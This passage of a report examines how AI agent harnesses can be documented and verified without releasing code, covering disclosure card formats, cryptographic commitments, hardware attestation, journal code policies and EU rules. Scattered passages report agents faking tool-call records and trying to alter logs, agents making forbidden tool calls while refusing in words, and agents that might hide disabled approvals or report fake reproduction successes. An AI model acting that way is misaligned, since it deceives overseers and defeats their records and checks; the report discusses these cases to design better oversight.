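Embedded assessors can read a developer's files, but everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. In 2026, researchers proposed four formats for describing a harness or its runs without releasing the code. A developer can also provide cryptographic evidence that a secret file has not changed, and sometimes that a particular run started with it, but this evidence cannot show that the file works as the developer claims.

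### Four record formats

Zhang and colleagues, whose coding experiment compared three harnesses, designed their Harness Card for benchmark results. It has seven layers:

- execution: where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps
- tools: what the model can call, and how the harness reports errors
- context: how much text the model receives, and how the harness shortens or retrieves old material
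- scheduling: when the agent retries, delegates or stops
- observability: which logs and saved states remain after a run
- verification: how the harness checks the agent's output
- governance: permissions, handling of passwords and points where a person must approve

The researchers filled in a card for their most elaborate harness. The card's context layer lists a 32,000-token limit and a search that retrieves the five most relevant earlier steps, and its scheduling layer lists three attempts at a failed action. Someone comparing two benchmark scores could use such cards to check whether both agents worked under the same limits.

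*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes HarnessCard, which is separate from the similarly named proposal. HarnessCard has nine required fields and two recommended ones. One required field covers how many agents a system contains and which of them review the others' work, so the developer of the hypothetical invoice agent would have to mention its second model. Another covers feedback, including hidden checks and help from people. A developer with a proprietary harness can describe it in more general terms if the card also states what the developer withheld, so readers would at least know that a component existed.

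He and colleagues also examined 63 publications to see which parts of a harness they emphasised. Permissions and other governance were a main subject in 9 of 25 engineering notes and similar documents, but in only 5 of 38 papers and benchmarks. The researchers selected the publications themselves, so these figures don't represent the whole literature, but they suggest that a required governance field would add information many academic papers leave out.

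Masters and colleagues propose rollout cards, which describe an agent's runs more than its harness. With a rollout card, the developer publishes a record of each run, including the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and any failures. The card also contains the rules used to compute a score from those runs, and a "drops manifest" listing the information left out of the score.

The rule for scoring missing submissions can change a comparison between harnesses. Two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran the same version of GPT-4o on 500 programming tasks. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 tasks and Agentless submitted nothing for four. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and 13.3 points if they are left out. A reader with the run records can calculate both figures.

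Run records can also reveal unsafe behaviour that the original researchers did not report. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 responses that a safety benchmark had classed as safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, almost always while refusing the request in words. The team found this without rerunning the agents, so outsiders could do the same for a system whose harness they had never seen.

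A full run record may reveal part of a secret harness. Every prompt in it contains whatever the memory module returned, and a competitor with thousands of prompts might work out the module's rules. Rollout cards therefore let the developer redact the record, restrict access to it or release only a summary. The card must give the reason and identify the missing fields.

Gertler and colleagues concentrate on changes over time. Their specification has 15 mandatory fields, which cover the harness's name and version, the model, the eight components and the following records:

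- The release record describes what the developer shipped.
- The declared changeable parts are those that may change after release, with the people or controls that authorise changes.
- The run-start record describes the configuration when a particular run began.
- The material-change record lists changes during the run to a component's configuration, the model or the ability to reverse changes. Each entry includes the old and new values, who requested and authorised the change, and how long it lasted.
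- The run-end record contains the final configuration and the outcome.

Even a harness that never changes during a run needs a run-start record, because a customer may have altered the default settings. Run-start records could have helped Claude Code's users discover when Anthropic lowered its default reasoning level in March 2026. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example from Claude Code's public documentation, which had enough information for the release fields. Claude Code produces none of the three run records in the form they propose, but the records could be partly reconstructed from its logs.

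### A record for an agent with a secret memory

The table applies the specification to the invoice agent, whose developer wants to keep its memory module's workings secret. The table combines a few fields to save space. The commitments are fingerprints of secret files.

| Field | Public entry | For the assessor only |
|---|---|---|
| Release and models | Version 3.2, May 4, 2026; names and versions of both models | The exact software build |
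| Orchestration and planning | The agent finds the contract and compares prices; a second model can send the result back twice | The test for a doubtful result |
| Context and memory | The module stores past disputes by supplier, deletes them after 12 months and gives the model up to five per invoice; commitment c | Configuration file m, random value r and the code that ranks disputes |
| Tool and action interfaces | Full list of tools | Internal addresses |
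| Operational knowledge | Topics the instructions cover; a separate commitment | Full text of the instructions |
| Sandboxing | No web access; read-only access to contracts | Details of unfixed flaws |
| Permission model | Approval limit and types of exception | Rule file and names of exempt suppliers |
| Verification and logs | Types of event in the logs; share of known overcharges the second model catches | The second model's instructions |
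| Execution runtime | Three retries; ten-minute limit | Recovery code |
| Declared changeable parts | Stored disputes may change during a run; memory settings and permissions may not | How the harness enforces this |
| Run-start configuration | Commitment to the whole configuration | The configuration itself |
| Material changes | Time of each change and the component affected | Old and new values; who requested and approved the change |
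| Run-end state | Outcome; commitment to the final configuration | Final configuration, logs and stored disputes |

An outsider who read the public column would know about the second model. A team rebuilding the agent could give its memory the same capacity and expiry date, but would still have to guess how the original ranks past disputes. The assessor could read the ranking code and check the public entries against the real files. This check might show, for example, that the configuration keeps disputes for three years instead of the published 12 months.

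Gertler and colleagues would let developers withhold source code and private prompts, but expect them to keep the files behind any published fingerprints so that an authorised person can inspect those files.

The last row includes the stored disputes because a new memory can change how an agent behaves, as Hagar's experiment showed. The specification treats a change as material if it alters a component's configuration, so a new memory might not count. An assessor investigating a bad payment would need the memories themselves as well as the settings.

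### The comparison with a software bill of materials

Gertler and colleagues cite as a precedent the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, usually with the supplier and version of each. The US government formalised the practice under Executive Order 14028. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with a list for each of its systems can quickly find which ones contain that component without needing their source code. The precedent supports the idea that a partial description in a standard format can be useful.

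A bill of materials works well when many products share a component, because readers can use its name and version to look up public information about its flaws. It is less helpful for a custom component. The invoice agent's memory module exists in only one product, so "memory module 3.2" would mean almost nothing to an outsider. A harness record therefore has to describe what a custom component does.

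A list of parts also leaves out settings. Two agents could contain identical software, with one allowed to pay up to $500 without approval and the other up to $50,000. A conventional bill of materials describes a release, so it also misses any changes an agent makes to its tools or permissions while it works. The run records are meant to supply this missing information.

No law specifically requires the record that Gertler and colleagues propose. They think leaderboards and institutional buyers are most likely to bring it into use, by making it a condition of entry or purchase.

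### Fixing a secret file with a commitment

A company that describes its memory settings in public but keeps the file secret could give an assessor a different file later. It can rule this out by publishing a commitment when it reports its results:

c = SHA-256(r || m)

Here m is the configuration file, r is a secret random value, and || means joining the two end to end. SHA-256 is a public function that turns an input of practically any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

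The company needs r because configuration files can be easy to guess. Suppose a competitor knows everything in the file except three settings. Two of them can each take 101 values and the other can take 500, which leaves 101 × 101 × 500, or about 5.1 million, possible files. If the company had published SHA-256(m), the competitor could calculate all of their fingerprints on an ordinary computer within seconds and find the match. With a random r of 256 bits, the competitor would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Using a new r for each release also hides whether the file has changed since the last release.

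Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring rules for benchmark papers count a plain fingerprint of the system prompt as disclosure. Readers can compare fingerprints to tell whether two runs used the same prompt, which they could not do from commitments alone if each used a fresh random value r. An outsider probably couldn't guess a long, original prompt and confirm it against the fingerprint, but might be able to do so for a short change to a well-known prompt.

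To check the memory file, the company and the assessor would take these steps:

1. The company generates r, calculates c and publishes c with the version number, in a place where it cannot later alter the entry.
2. It keeps exact copies of r and m, since even an extra space in m would cause a mismatch.
3. It gives both to the assessor in confidence.
4. The assessor calculates SHA-256(r || m) and compares the result with the published c.

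A match proves that the file hasn't changed since the company published c, but the agent may have used a different file when it caught 95% of overcharges. The company could also publish ten commitments and later open whichever looked best, so readers should expect one clearly labelled commitment per component and release.

Separate commitments let the company show the memory file to one assessor and the instructions to another. The company can also publish r and m once the component has lost its commercial value, after which anyone could repeat the check.

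### Attestation from trusted hardware

To link the file to a run, an outsider needs evidence of what the computer loaded. A check inside the agent's own software can catch some mistakes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates one that compares the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if any differ. But the check runs in the same process as the system around it and produces no signed report, so an outsider would have to trust whoever controlled that software.

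Attestation relies on hardware outside the developer's control to check which program the developer is running. The developer runs the program in an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects its contents even from the machine's operator. As the program loads, the enclave's hardware or firmware calculates a fingerprint of it. The platform then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key the developer cannot obtain. If the program's source is public, a reader can calculate the expected fingerprint and compare the two.

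Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this method to test a secret model on secret questions. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the auditor encrypts the questions and test code, and both send their files to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a score with a signed report, which includes fingerprints of the weights, questions and code. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches and signs a report linking the answer to the audit. The company therefore cannot have one model tested and serve customers another without detection, a problem that a commitment leaves open.

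The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and sent a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
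| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the prices in the paper's table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the prices for the ordinary processor and the GPU. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version, which helps to explain its lower accuracy.

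Most of the overhead came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave with a GPU would reduce it to about five times, but they did not test this. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) report that their system, Omega, matched the performance of unprotected systems. Omega runs on newer processors and GPUs, both of which support enclaves. The two teams tested different workloads, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the earlier prototype's high overhead is a poor guide to the overhead of attestation on suitable hardware.

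*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to agents with secret instructions. The developer puts a public program in the enclave and loads its undisclosed agent into that program. The program contains a guardrail that checks the agent's messages and can also check its tool calls. A signed report then identifies the public program and links it to the user's message and the agent's response.

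The team tested this design on the OpenClaw assistant. Verification detected all ten attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the report, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and each report added another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a larger rented computer, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

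These reports prove that the guardrail ran, but they do not identify the secret agent. If the invoice agent's developer used this design and changed the agent's memory settings, the signed fingerprint would stay the same. To make such a change detectable, the public program could calculate SHA-256(r || m) for the memory file as it loads and include the result in the signed report. If the result matched the published c, readers would know that the run started with the committed file, without seeing its contents. The public program would also have to stop the agent from replacing the file later in the run.

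Omega combines fingerprints of an agent's code, model and other parts into one signed identity, and records the agent's actions in a log designed to reveal tampering. But it is not designed to withstand physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

Readers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which result to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the developer's secret files.

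A report of what ran also does not show that it worked. The content guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test. Its code has to be public, so a dishonest developer could practise getting harmful responses past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data or relying on trusted hardware. The invoice agent's developer could prove that the file behind c deletes disputes after 12 months, while keeping the ranking settings secret. Anyone could check the proof without having to rely on an assessor for that claim.

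In principle, the developer could go further and prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, but the time needed to compute the proof is an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing method for language models and other machine learning systems as "orders of magnitude slower", but give no measured figure. If such a proof took only 100 times as long as their enclave prototype, the 15-hour job would take about two months. An agent also calls its model many times in one run, and the developer would need to prove each call.

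A proof about a short configuration file takes far less computation, so it is more realistic. Like a commitment, though, it establishes something only about the file, and the developer would still need attestation to show that the agent had loaded it.

### Where the records can fail

Gertler and colleagues want harnesses to generate their own records, because documents that people maintain separately soon go out of date. But an agent that can turn off an approval step may also be able to leave that change out of the record. They therefore recommend storing the record where the agent cannot write to it, logging each change at the point where it takes effect, and comparing the record with an independent observation of the configuration.

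Protected storage and signing can guard transcripts against later changes, but they do not correct information that was false when it arrived. Gertler and colleagues cite an outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which found that agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from those the system executed. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some faked material, all of it small in scale. Agents also tried to change earlier entries, although the investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

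Logs can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. They split one repository in two, making 51 cases. In 31, the software dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it included serious failures in the score, and in the other nine it logged failures separately from the score. Numbering the entries in a log can expose a deletion, but not an event that the harness never recorded. Gertler and colleagues would require developers to declare which components they cannot observe.

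Remote services are harder to verify because they run on someone else's computers. The OpenClaw agent in Jin and colleagues' experiment sent its requests to GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The public program can prove that it contacted the genuine service, but not which version of the model answered or what other instructions the service added. Codex's encrypted compaction step has the same problem. If the invoice agent's memory module used a rented database, the commitment might fix the database's address and settings, but the database's owner could still change how it ranked results. The owner would have to provide its own attestation, or the developer would have to move the database into the enclave.

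A card can also be accurate but too vague to help anyone rebuild the system. In the short card for their full harness, Zhang and colleagues describe the permission rules as "allowlist-oriented tool governance", meaning that the agent may use only approved tools, but they don't name the tools. A longer table in the paper adds many details, such as a check for lost context every five steps and the types of error that trigger a retry. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the level of detail needed to reproduce their experiment, but the table doesn't name the approved tools either, or give the wording of the agent's check on its own work.

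The sample HarnessCard from He and colleagues has similar gaps, with entries such as "bounded retries" that give no number. A developer could fill in every required field this way and reveal very little. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested which fields are sufficient, or how commercial secrecy affects what developers write in them.

An assessor could test whether a component's public card is detailed enough by having a second team rebuild the component from it. For the invoice agent, the team would build a memory module that keeps disputes for 12 months and returns up to five. The assessor would then run the original and rebuilt agents on the same invoices. If the original caught 95% of overcharges and the rebuilt agent caught 70%, the card would probably be missing something important. Unlike the teams that rebuilt AlphaEvolve, the assessor would have both modules and could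 look for the missing detail.

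## What journals and conferences ask authors to show

Peer reviewers are often the only outsiders who examine a study closely before publication, and the journal or conference decides how much of the code they can see. Many venues now require or encourage authors to release code, but they also grant exceptions. Even when a paper about an agent comes with public code, that code can depend on services that run only on the developer's servers. Most of the arguments that editors now face about agents came up in two earlier disputes, over a breast cancer screening model and a protein model.

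### What a reviewer can test

When authors don't want to publish their code, an editor can still accept the paper on several different terms.

| Arrangement | What a reviewer can test | What a reader can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Whether the code runs, matches the paper and returns the result | Repeat the reviewer's tests and build on the code |
| Release on request | The same, if the authors supply the code before the decision | Ask the authors, and accept their terms |
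| Confidential access for reviewers | The same as for public release, in the time available | Trust the reviewers |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) | Whether the method makes sense | Rebuild the program and guess the missing details |
| Editor's exemption | The text, the data and any outputs or hosted service | Test whatever the authors provide |

A reviewer with the invoice agent's code would discover the second model that checks its results, but pseudocode could leave that model out, since it includes only the steps the authors chose to write down. Pseudocode can also expose a contradiction without resolving it, as AlphaEvolve's did over which programs return to the store.

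### Google Health's screening model

In January 2020, *Nature* published a study in which a Google Health system appeared to identify breast cancer more accurately than radiologists. The journal later published an objection by 31 scientists, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues). According to The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research*, they complained that Google had not released the trained model. They also complained that Google had named the software it used but left out training details such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the number of passes through the data. Haibe-Kains compared this to a cake recipe that lists ingredients without amounts.

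Some of the patient data was private too. The critics suggested that Google could instead release the model's prediction and the correct diagnosis for each case, so others could repeat the statistical analysis.

In *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Google researchers McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) wrote that the missing training details were "of scant scientific value and limited utility to researchers outside our organization". They defended keeping the model private as a way to support future innovation, and argued that releasing the data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients.

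The privacy argument is reasonable for the patient data but does not apply to the learning rate. The claim about scientific value is harder to judge. Some of Google's code may have been useful only on its own computers, and authors can be right that an omission matters little. The design of AlphaEvolve's undisclosed program store, for example, seems to matter little on many problems, but outsiders had to run experiments to learn this. If authors alone decide which details have scientific value, reviewers cannot catch a mistake in that decision.

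The critics' suggestion about predictions also works well for agents, as Leni's published answers show. Releasing the trained model would be less useful for an agent than for a screening system. A hospital with Google's model could have tried it on its own scans, but someone with only an agent's model would still lack the agent's instructions, tools, memory and checks.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. The paper included pseudocode, and DeepMind offered a web server in place of the code. According to the GGR Newsletter, researchers could make only ten predictions a day. The Fraser Lab, a structural biology group, complained that the server accepted only 20 natural metabolites and ions, and that outsiders could not reproduce the paper's figures.

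Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that one of the reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had repeatedly asked for the code without success. On May 14, Dunbrack and other scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest. They accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but objected to a company gaining a journal's approval for work that nobody else could reproduce. In their view, the paper's level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company's website. They also accused *Nature* of applying its code policy unequally.

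*Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from the biochemists' society ASBMB, reports that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity and ethics as the reasons for the exception. The journal also defended its decision in an editorial, acknowledging that the full code was unavailable and that DeepMind restricted uses such as drug development. The Fraser Lab read the editorial as arguing that companies would stop publishing if held to the usual rules, and dismissed that argument as an excuse for favouring them.

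The editorial's argument has some merit, because a company can announce a result without peer review. The opinion article proposed that DeepMind do this in a preprint or blog post until it could release everything needed to reproduce the work. Reviewers would not have checked the text and data, but readers would not have assumed that the paper met *Nature*'s code policy.

DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on November 11, 2024, six months after the paper. According to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), the code was for non-commercial use only, and researchers had to apply for the model's parameters. Approval took two or three days. An application form can screen out some dangerous users, but a ban on commercial use does little for biosecurity, so the terms suggest that commercial concerns were at least part of the reason for the delay.

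AlphaFold 3 was easier to release than many agents would be. With the code and parameters, an approved researcher can run the whole model and compare its predictions with structures measured in a laboratory. An agent's developer often pays another company for access to the language model and has no right to release it.

### What the policies require

*Nature* has had a rule about code since 2014. EASE's *Code share* (2015) summarises the original version, which required authors to state whether code central to their conclusions was available and to disclose restrictions on access, so they could comply by stating that the code was unavailable. By the time of the AlphaFold 3 dispute, the policy quoted in the GGR Newsletter required authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", though the editors decide which qualifications are undue.

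*Science* requires authors to include all data and code in the paper or deposit them in a permanent public repository. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) notes that the journal makes exceptions, for example when release would raise security concerns. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes a project that used software to measure data and code sharing in 2,680 *Science* articles from 2021 to 2024. Counting repositories does not establish whether the code in them is complete.

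A policy that covers only "code" lets authors argue that an agent's prompts are exempt because they are written in English. The evaluation code that Microsoft reportedly agreed to share for its *Science* paper on MAI-DxO does not contain the prompts for the simulated panel of doctors.

The journal *PLOS Biology* has one of the clearest rules. Its *Code Availability* policy requires authors to publish all the code they wrote that others would need to replicate the findings, unless specific legal or ethical restrictions prevent it. Editors and reviewers should have the code from submission, so a reviewer in Dunbrack's position could cite the policy. According to the journal's *Code Sharing Guidance*, the rule applies to new manuscripts from January 1, 2026.

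*Code Availability*, the policy of the sister journal PLOS Computational Biology, allows exceptions for reasons that include export controls and the danger of misuse. Authors must declare the restriction at submission, the editors assess it, and readers can then request the code from a named contact. The policy does not list commercial value as a reason, but it does not override contracts either, so a company that had licensed part of its harness from a supplier might still qualify for an exception.

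*Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* examined 171 journals from 17 publishers and found that nearly all had a policy on research data, but enforceable requirements were uncommon.

Machine learning researchers often publish at conferences instead of in journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, encourages but does not require authors to submit code. It expects each paper to come with enough information to reproduce its results, but accepts a description of the code as one way to provide this (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). It "strongly" recommends sharing code in its track for reproducibility studies, but does not require it there either (NeurIPS, 2026).

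The handbook does contain a useful principle for agents. Submitted code should ideally run without anything else, and authors must explain if it doesn't. One acceptable explanation is that the code depends on paid or closed software, as long as that software does not include the algorithm they claim as their contribution. By that standard, the code for a paper about a new memory design could call a rented language model but not a closed version of the memory. Kosmos would fail the test because its developers present the undisclosed world model as the main advance. However, the principle applies only to authors who choose to submit code.

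None of these policies covers a company's announcement on its own website, so a developer can avoid them by not submitting its work to a journal or conference.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

On May 19, 2026, *Nature* published papers on FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, two agent systems that propose scientific hypotheses. The two developers offer outsiders very different kinds of access.

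Robin searches the literature for possible drugs, suggests experiments for people to carry out, analyses the results and proposes further drugs. Its developers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and it suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) announced that the code was open source and came with example records of runs.

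The public code for FutureHouse's *Robin* depends on a commercial service. According to the repository's instructions, users must buy credits from Edison Scientific to use the literature search agents and need access to Edison's platform for the data analysis. Users can read and change the program that coordinates the work, but the agents that do much of it run on Edison's servers. If Edison updates those agents, the same public code may give different results.

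The released program also differs from the one that produced the original results. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experiments used a version that chose its own next step. Because that version almost always chose the same order, the team rewrote it as a fixed sequence, which was more stable and easier to use. They disclosed the change, and it was probably sensible, but someone who runs the public code is testing a closely related system and cannot find out what happened the few times the original chose a different order.

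The data analysis agent deserves particular attention from reviewers. In the 2025 preprint, its analysis showed that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of test particles 7.5-fold, while a human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase. Both results suggest a benefit, but the agent's figure is more than four times as large. The human analyst took an extra step to remove background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so the step doesn't obviously explain the gap. They report that all the agent's run records are available on FutureHouse's platform, so a reviewer could trace how the agent reached 7.5 even without its code.

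Google offers access to Co-Scientist as a hosted system. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a supervisor that coordinates specialised agents. Google first gave outside researchers access through a programme for trusted testers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), names six of the agents, including one that criticises hypotheses and one that ranks them in a tournament. It invites individual researchers to register for a tool based on the system and mentions a preview for organisations such as Bayer Crop Science, but does not mention a code release. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *Co-Scientist (Google)*, lists the system as closed.

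A scientist with access can give Co-Scientist a new problem and judge its proposals, which is a better test of its usefulness than reading the code. But the scientist cannot switch off the tournament to see whether it improves the proposals, or confirm that the hosted version matches the one in the paper. Google has also added filters that flag unethical research goals, so a refusal might come from a filter rather than the agents described in the paper.

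*Nature* published a paper on a third system, Google's Empirical Research Assistance, on the same day. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) write in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that a prototype built with the system's help is available to trusted testers.

Developers can release much more than this. Scripps AI Enablement also lists OpenScientist, a biomedical research agent from Washington University in St. Louis and its partners. Its code is public under a licence that permits commercial use, and anyone can use the agent free through a website. When the team first described it, in a preprint, no journal policy required them to release the code.

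### The limits of confidential review

A company that won't publish its harness could give reviewers confidential access, which seems a fair compromise, and NeurIPS already has suitable rules. Reviewers may use submitted code only for the review, may not share it, and may not use its ideas in their own work until the authors have made them public and given permission. NeurIPS intends this confidentiality to be temporary, since authors should provide public links once a paper is accepted, but the company would be asking for it to continue after publication.

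Reviewers would also need enough time to use the code. Under NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), they had four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, the same timetable as the main track. A single Kosmos run can take 12 hours. To repeat Robin's experiments, a reviewer would need a laboratory and cells that had been growing for more than a week.

Even a simple claim can require a lot of runs. Suppose a reviewer tests the invoice agent on 100 invoices that contain known overcharges. If the agent really catches 95%, the standard error is

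√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. That is enough to expose an agent that catches only 80%, but not to tell 95% from 92%. To narrow the interval to 1 point either way, the reviewer would need about 1,800 invoices. Somebody would also have to pay for the model calls. The authors could provide an account, but then they might be able to see what the reviewer was testing.

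Hosted agents also cause a problem at conferences that hide authors' identities from reviewers. NeurIPS requires the paper, code and links to be anonymous. Authors can easily remove their names from a file, but Robin's code would still direct reviewers to Edison's website.

The people best able to judge a commercial harness may work for a competitor. NeurIPS automatically treats reviewers as having a conflict of interest if they share a recent employer with an author, have written a paper with one in the past three years, or have certain personal ties to one. These definitions do not cover someone who builds a rival agent at another company, although that reviewer can declare a conflict voluntarily. The ban on reviewers using other people's ideas is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer who has seen a clever retry rule cannot easily forget it. An editor could choose only academics, but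 they may know less about how such products fail.

Readers gain much less from confidential review than reviewers do. If reviewers ran the invoice agent and were satisfied, a reader has more reason to believe the 95% figure but still cannot rebuild the memory module. The reader may not know whether the reviewers ran the code or just glanced at it. Embedded assessors such as METR at least publish reports on what they examined. Journals could ask reviewers for a short public note giving the version they tested, the number of runs and the results. The authors could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the reviewed files.

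### Preparing code for agents to run

Reviewers might save time by giving the work to an AI agent. Lin (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents*, argues that researchers should now prepare their code mainly for agents to run, because people increasingly ask an agent to reproduce a result instead of reading the documentation themselves. An agent can keep working through a long installation and can often repair a wrong file path, but it can also run out of budget, lose track of its instructions or invent a fix that doesn't work.

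Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, bases his advice on his experience adapting Anserini, his group's software for research on search engines. He recommends small tools with built-in explanations of their options, and written instructions, called skills, for combining the tools to do a particular task. If a user asks an agent to reproduce a standard result on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and texts, the agent has to work out that the user probably means a certain subset of 6,980 queries, find the matching index, run the search and compare the score with the published one. A skill gives the steps, the expected score and fixes for common errors. Longer reference material should go in separate files, because too much text at once can confuse the agent.

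Lin relies on his own experience and acknowledges that current agents can often manage without such preparation if they use more tokens. His argument for releasing imperfect code is stronger. An agent can work from incomplete code and repair faults such as a broken file path, so authors have less reason to wait until their code is tidy. But it cannot recover an approval threshold that the authors never released, and might instead insert a plausible number and report that the reproduction succeeded.

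Lin would count a reproduction as successful if its outputs match the expected results, however poor the code. He expects people to discover a fake, such as a program with the answers written into it, when they try to build on the work, but a reviewer has to decide before then. Matching scores are also weak evidence that two systems work the same way, as the AlphaEvolve rebuilds showed. For an agent system, the expected result should be a range over a stated number of runs.

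Lin regards skills as programs written in ordinary language, because an agent carries them out. If journals agreed, a rule requiring authors to release all their code would also cover an agent's standing instructions, including those for MAI-DxO's panel of doctors.

Confidential review makes Lin's approach harder to follow. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submitted code with any language model it has not approved, so a reviewer cannot give a secret harness to an unapproved commercial agent and ask it to reproduce the results. Once the code is public, the restriction no longer applies and any reader can try this.

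## What regulators can demand and keep confidential

Some laws require a company to show regulators what it withholds from everyone else, and require the regulators to keep it secret. A developer can't avoid these laws by publishing somewhere else, as it can with a journal's code policy. So far the laws apply to few harnesses. The European Union has postponed its most detailed documentation rules until at least December 2027, and most of the rules that already apply concern models.

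A system of confidential disclosure needs four rules. A duty to document requires the company to describe in writing how its product works. A power to request lets the regulator obtain that description and ask for more information. A duty of confidentiality forbids officials from passing it on. A redaction rule determines what the company may remove from the public version and whether it must explain the removal.

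| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical files and logs | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act: model documentation and evaluations | Law, applies now | Providers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act: AI Office's powers over AI systems | Law, applies now | Mainly companies that make both the model and the system |
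| California SB 53 | Law, applies now | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Law, enacted in 2026 | Developers of certain decision-making technology |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law, enacted in 2025 | AI businesses within its scope |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Companies that signed it |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Federal proposals, not law | Developers of the most advanced models |

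### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest documentation duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. The Act does not list invoice checking as a high-risk use. The developer of the hypothetical invoice agent could therefore keep the agent's memory module secret without writing a technical file for any authority. The same is true of an ordinary programming agent.

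Suppose the company adapts its agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The memory module now stores recruiters' past decisions and gives the model the five most similar ones for each new applicant. If the recruiters used to reject older applicants, the agent might do the same, so a regulator would have good reason to examine the module.

Article 11 would require the company to write a technical file. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, any outside tools the company used, test reports, and changes planned in advance. The file must also explain how software components "build on or feed into each other", so the company could not leave out the module, although it could do so in a research paper.

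But Annex IV does not mention memory, standing instructions or permission rules by name, and it does not specify how much detail to give. One company might write only that past decisions inform new assessments. Another might give the retrieval rule, the number of decisions and their expiry date. An official could ask the first company for more, but only after noticing that something was missing. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form.

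Gertler and colleagues point out that Article 12 also requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. A log of which past decisions the module returned would help explain why the agent ranked an applicant low. But Article 12 does not specifically require companies to log these retrievals, so some may not.

*Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, full access to the system's documentation and its training and test data, as far as they need it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. An official investigating the memory module would therefore start with the documentation, then test the agent, and ask for the ranking code last.

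Article 74 doesn't specify whether prompts and configuration files count as documentation or as source code. Classifying them as source code would help the company, because officials must meet more conditions to request source code. Under a journal's policy, by contrast, a narrow definition of code helps authors who want to withhold their prompts.

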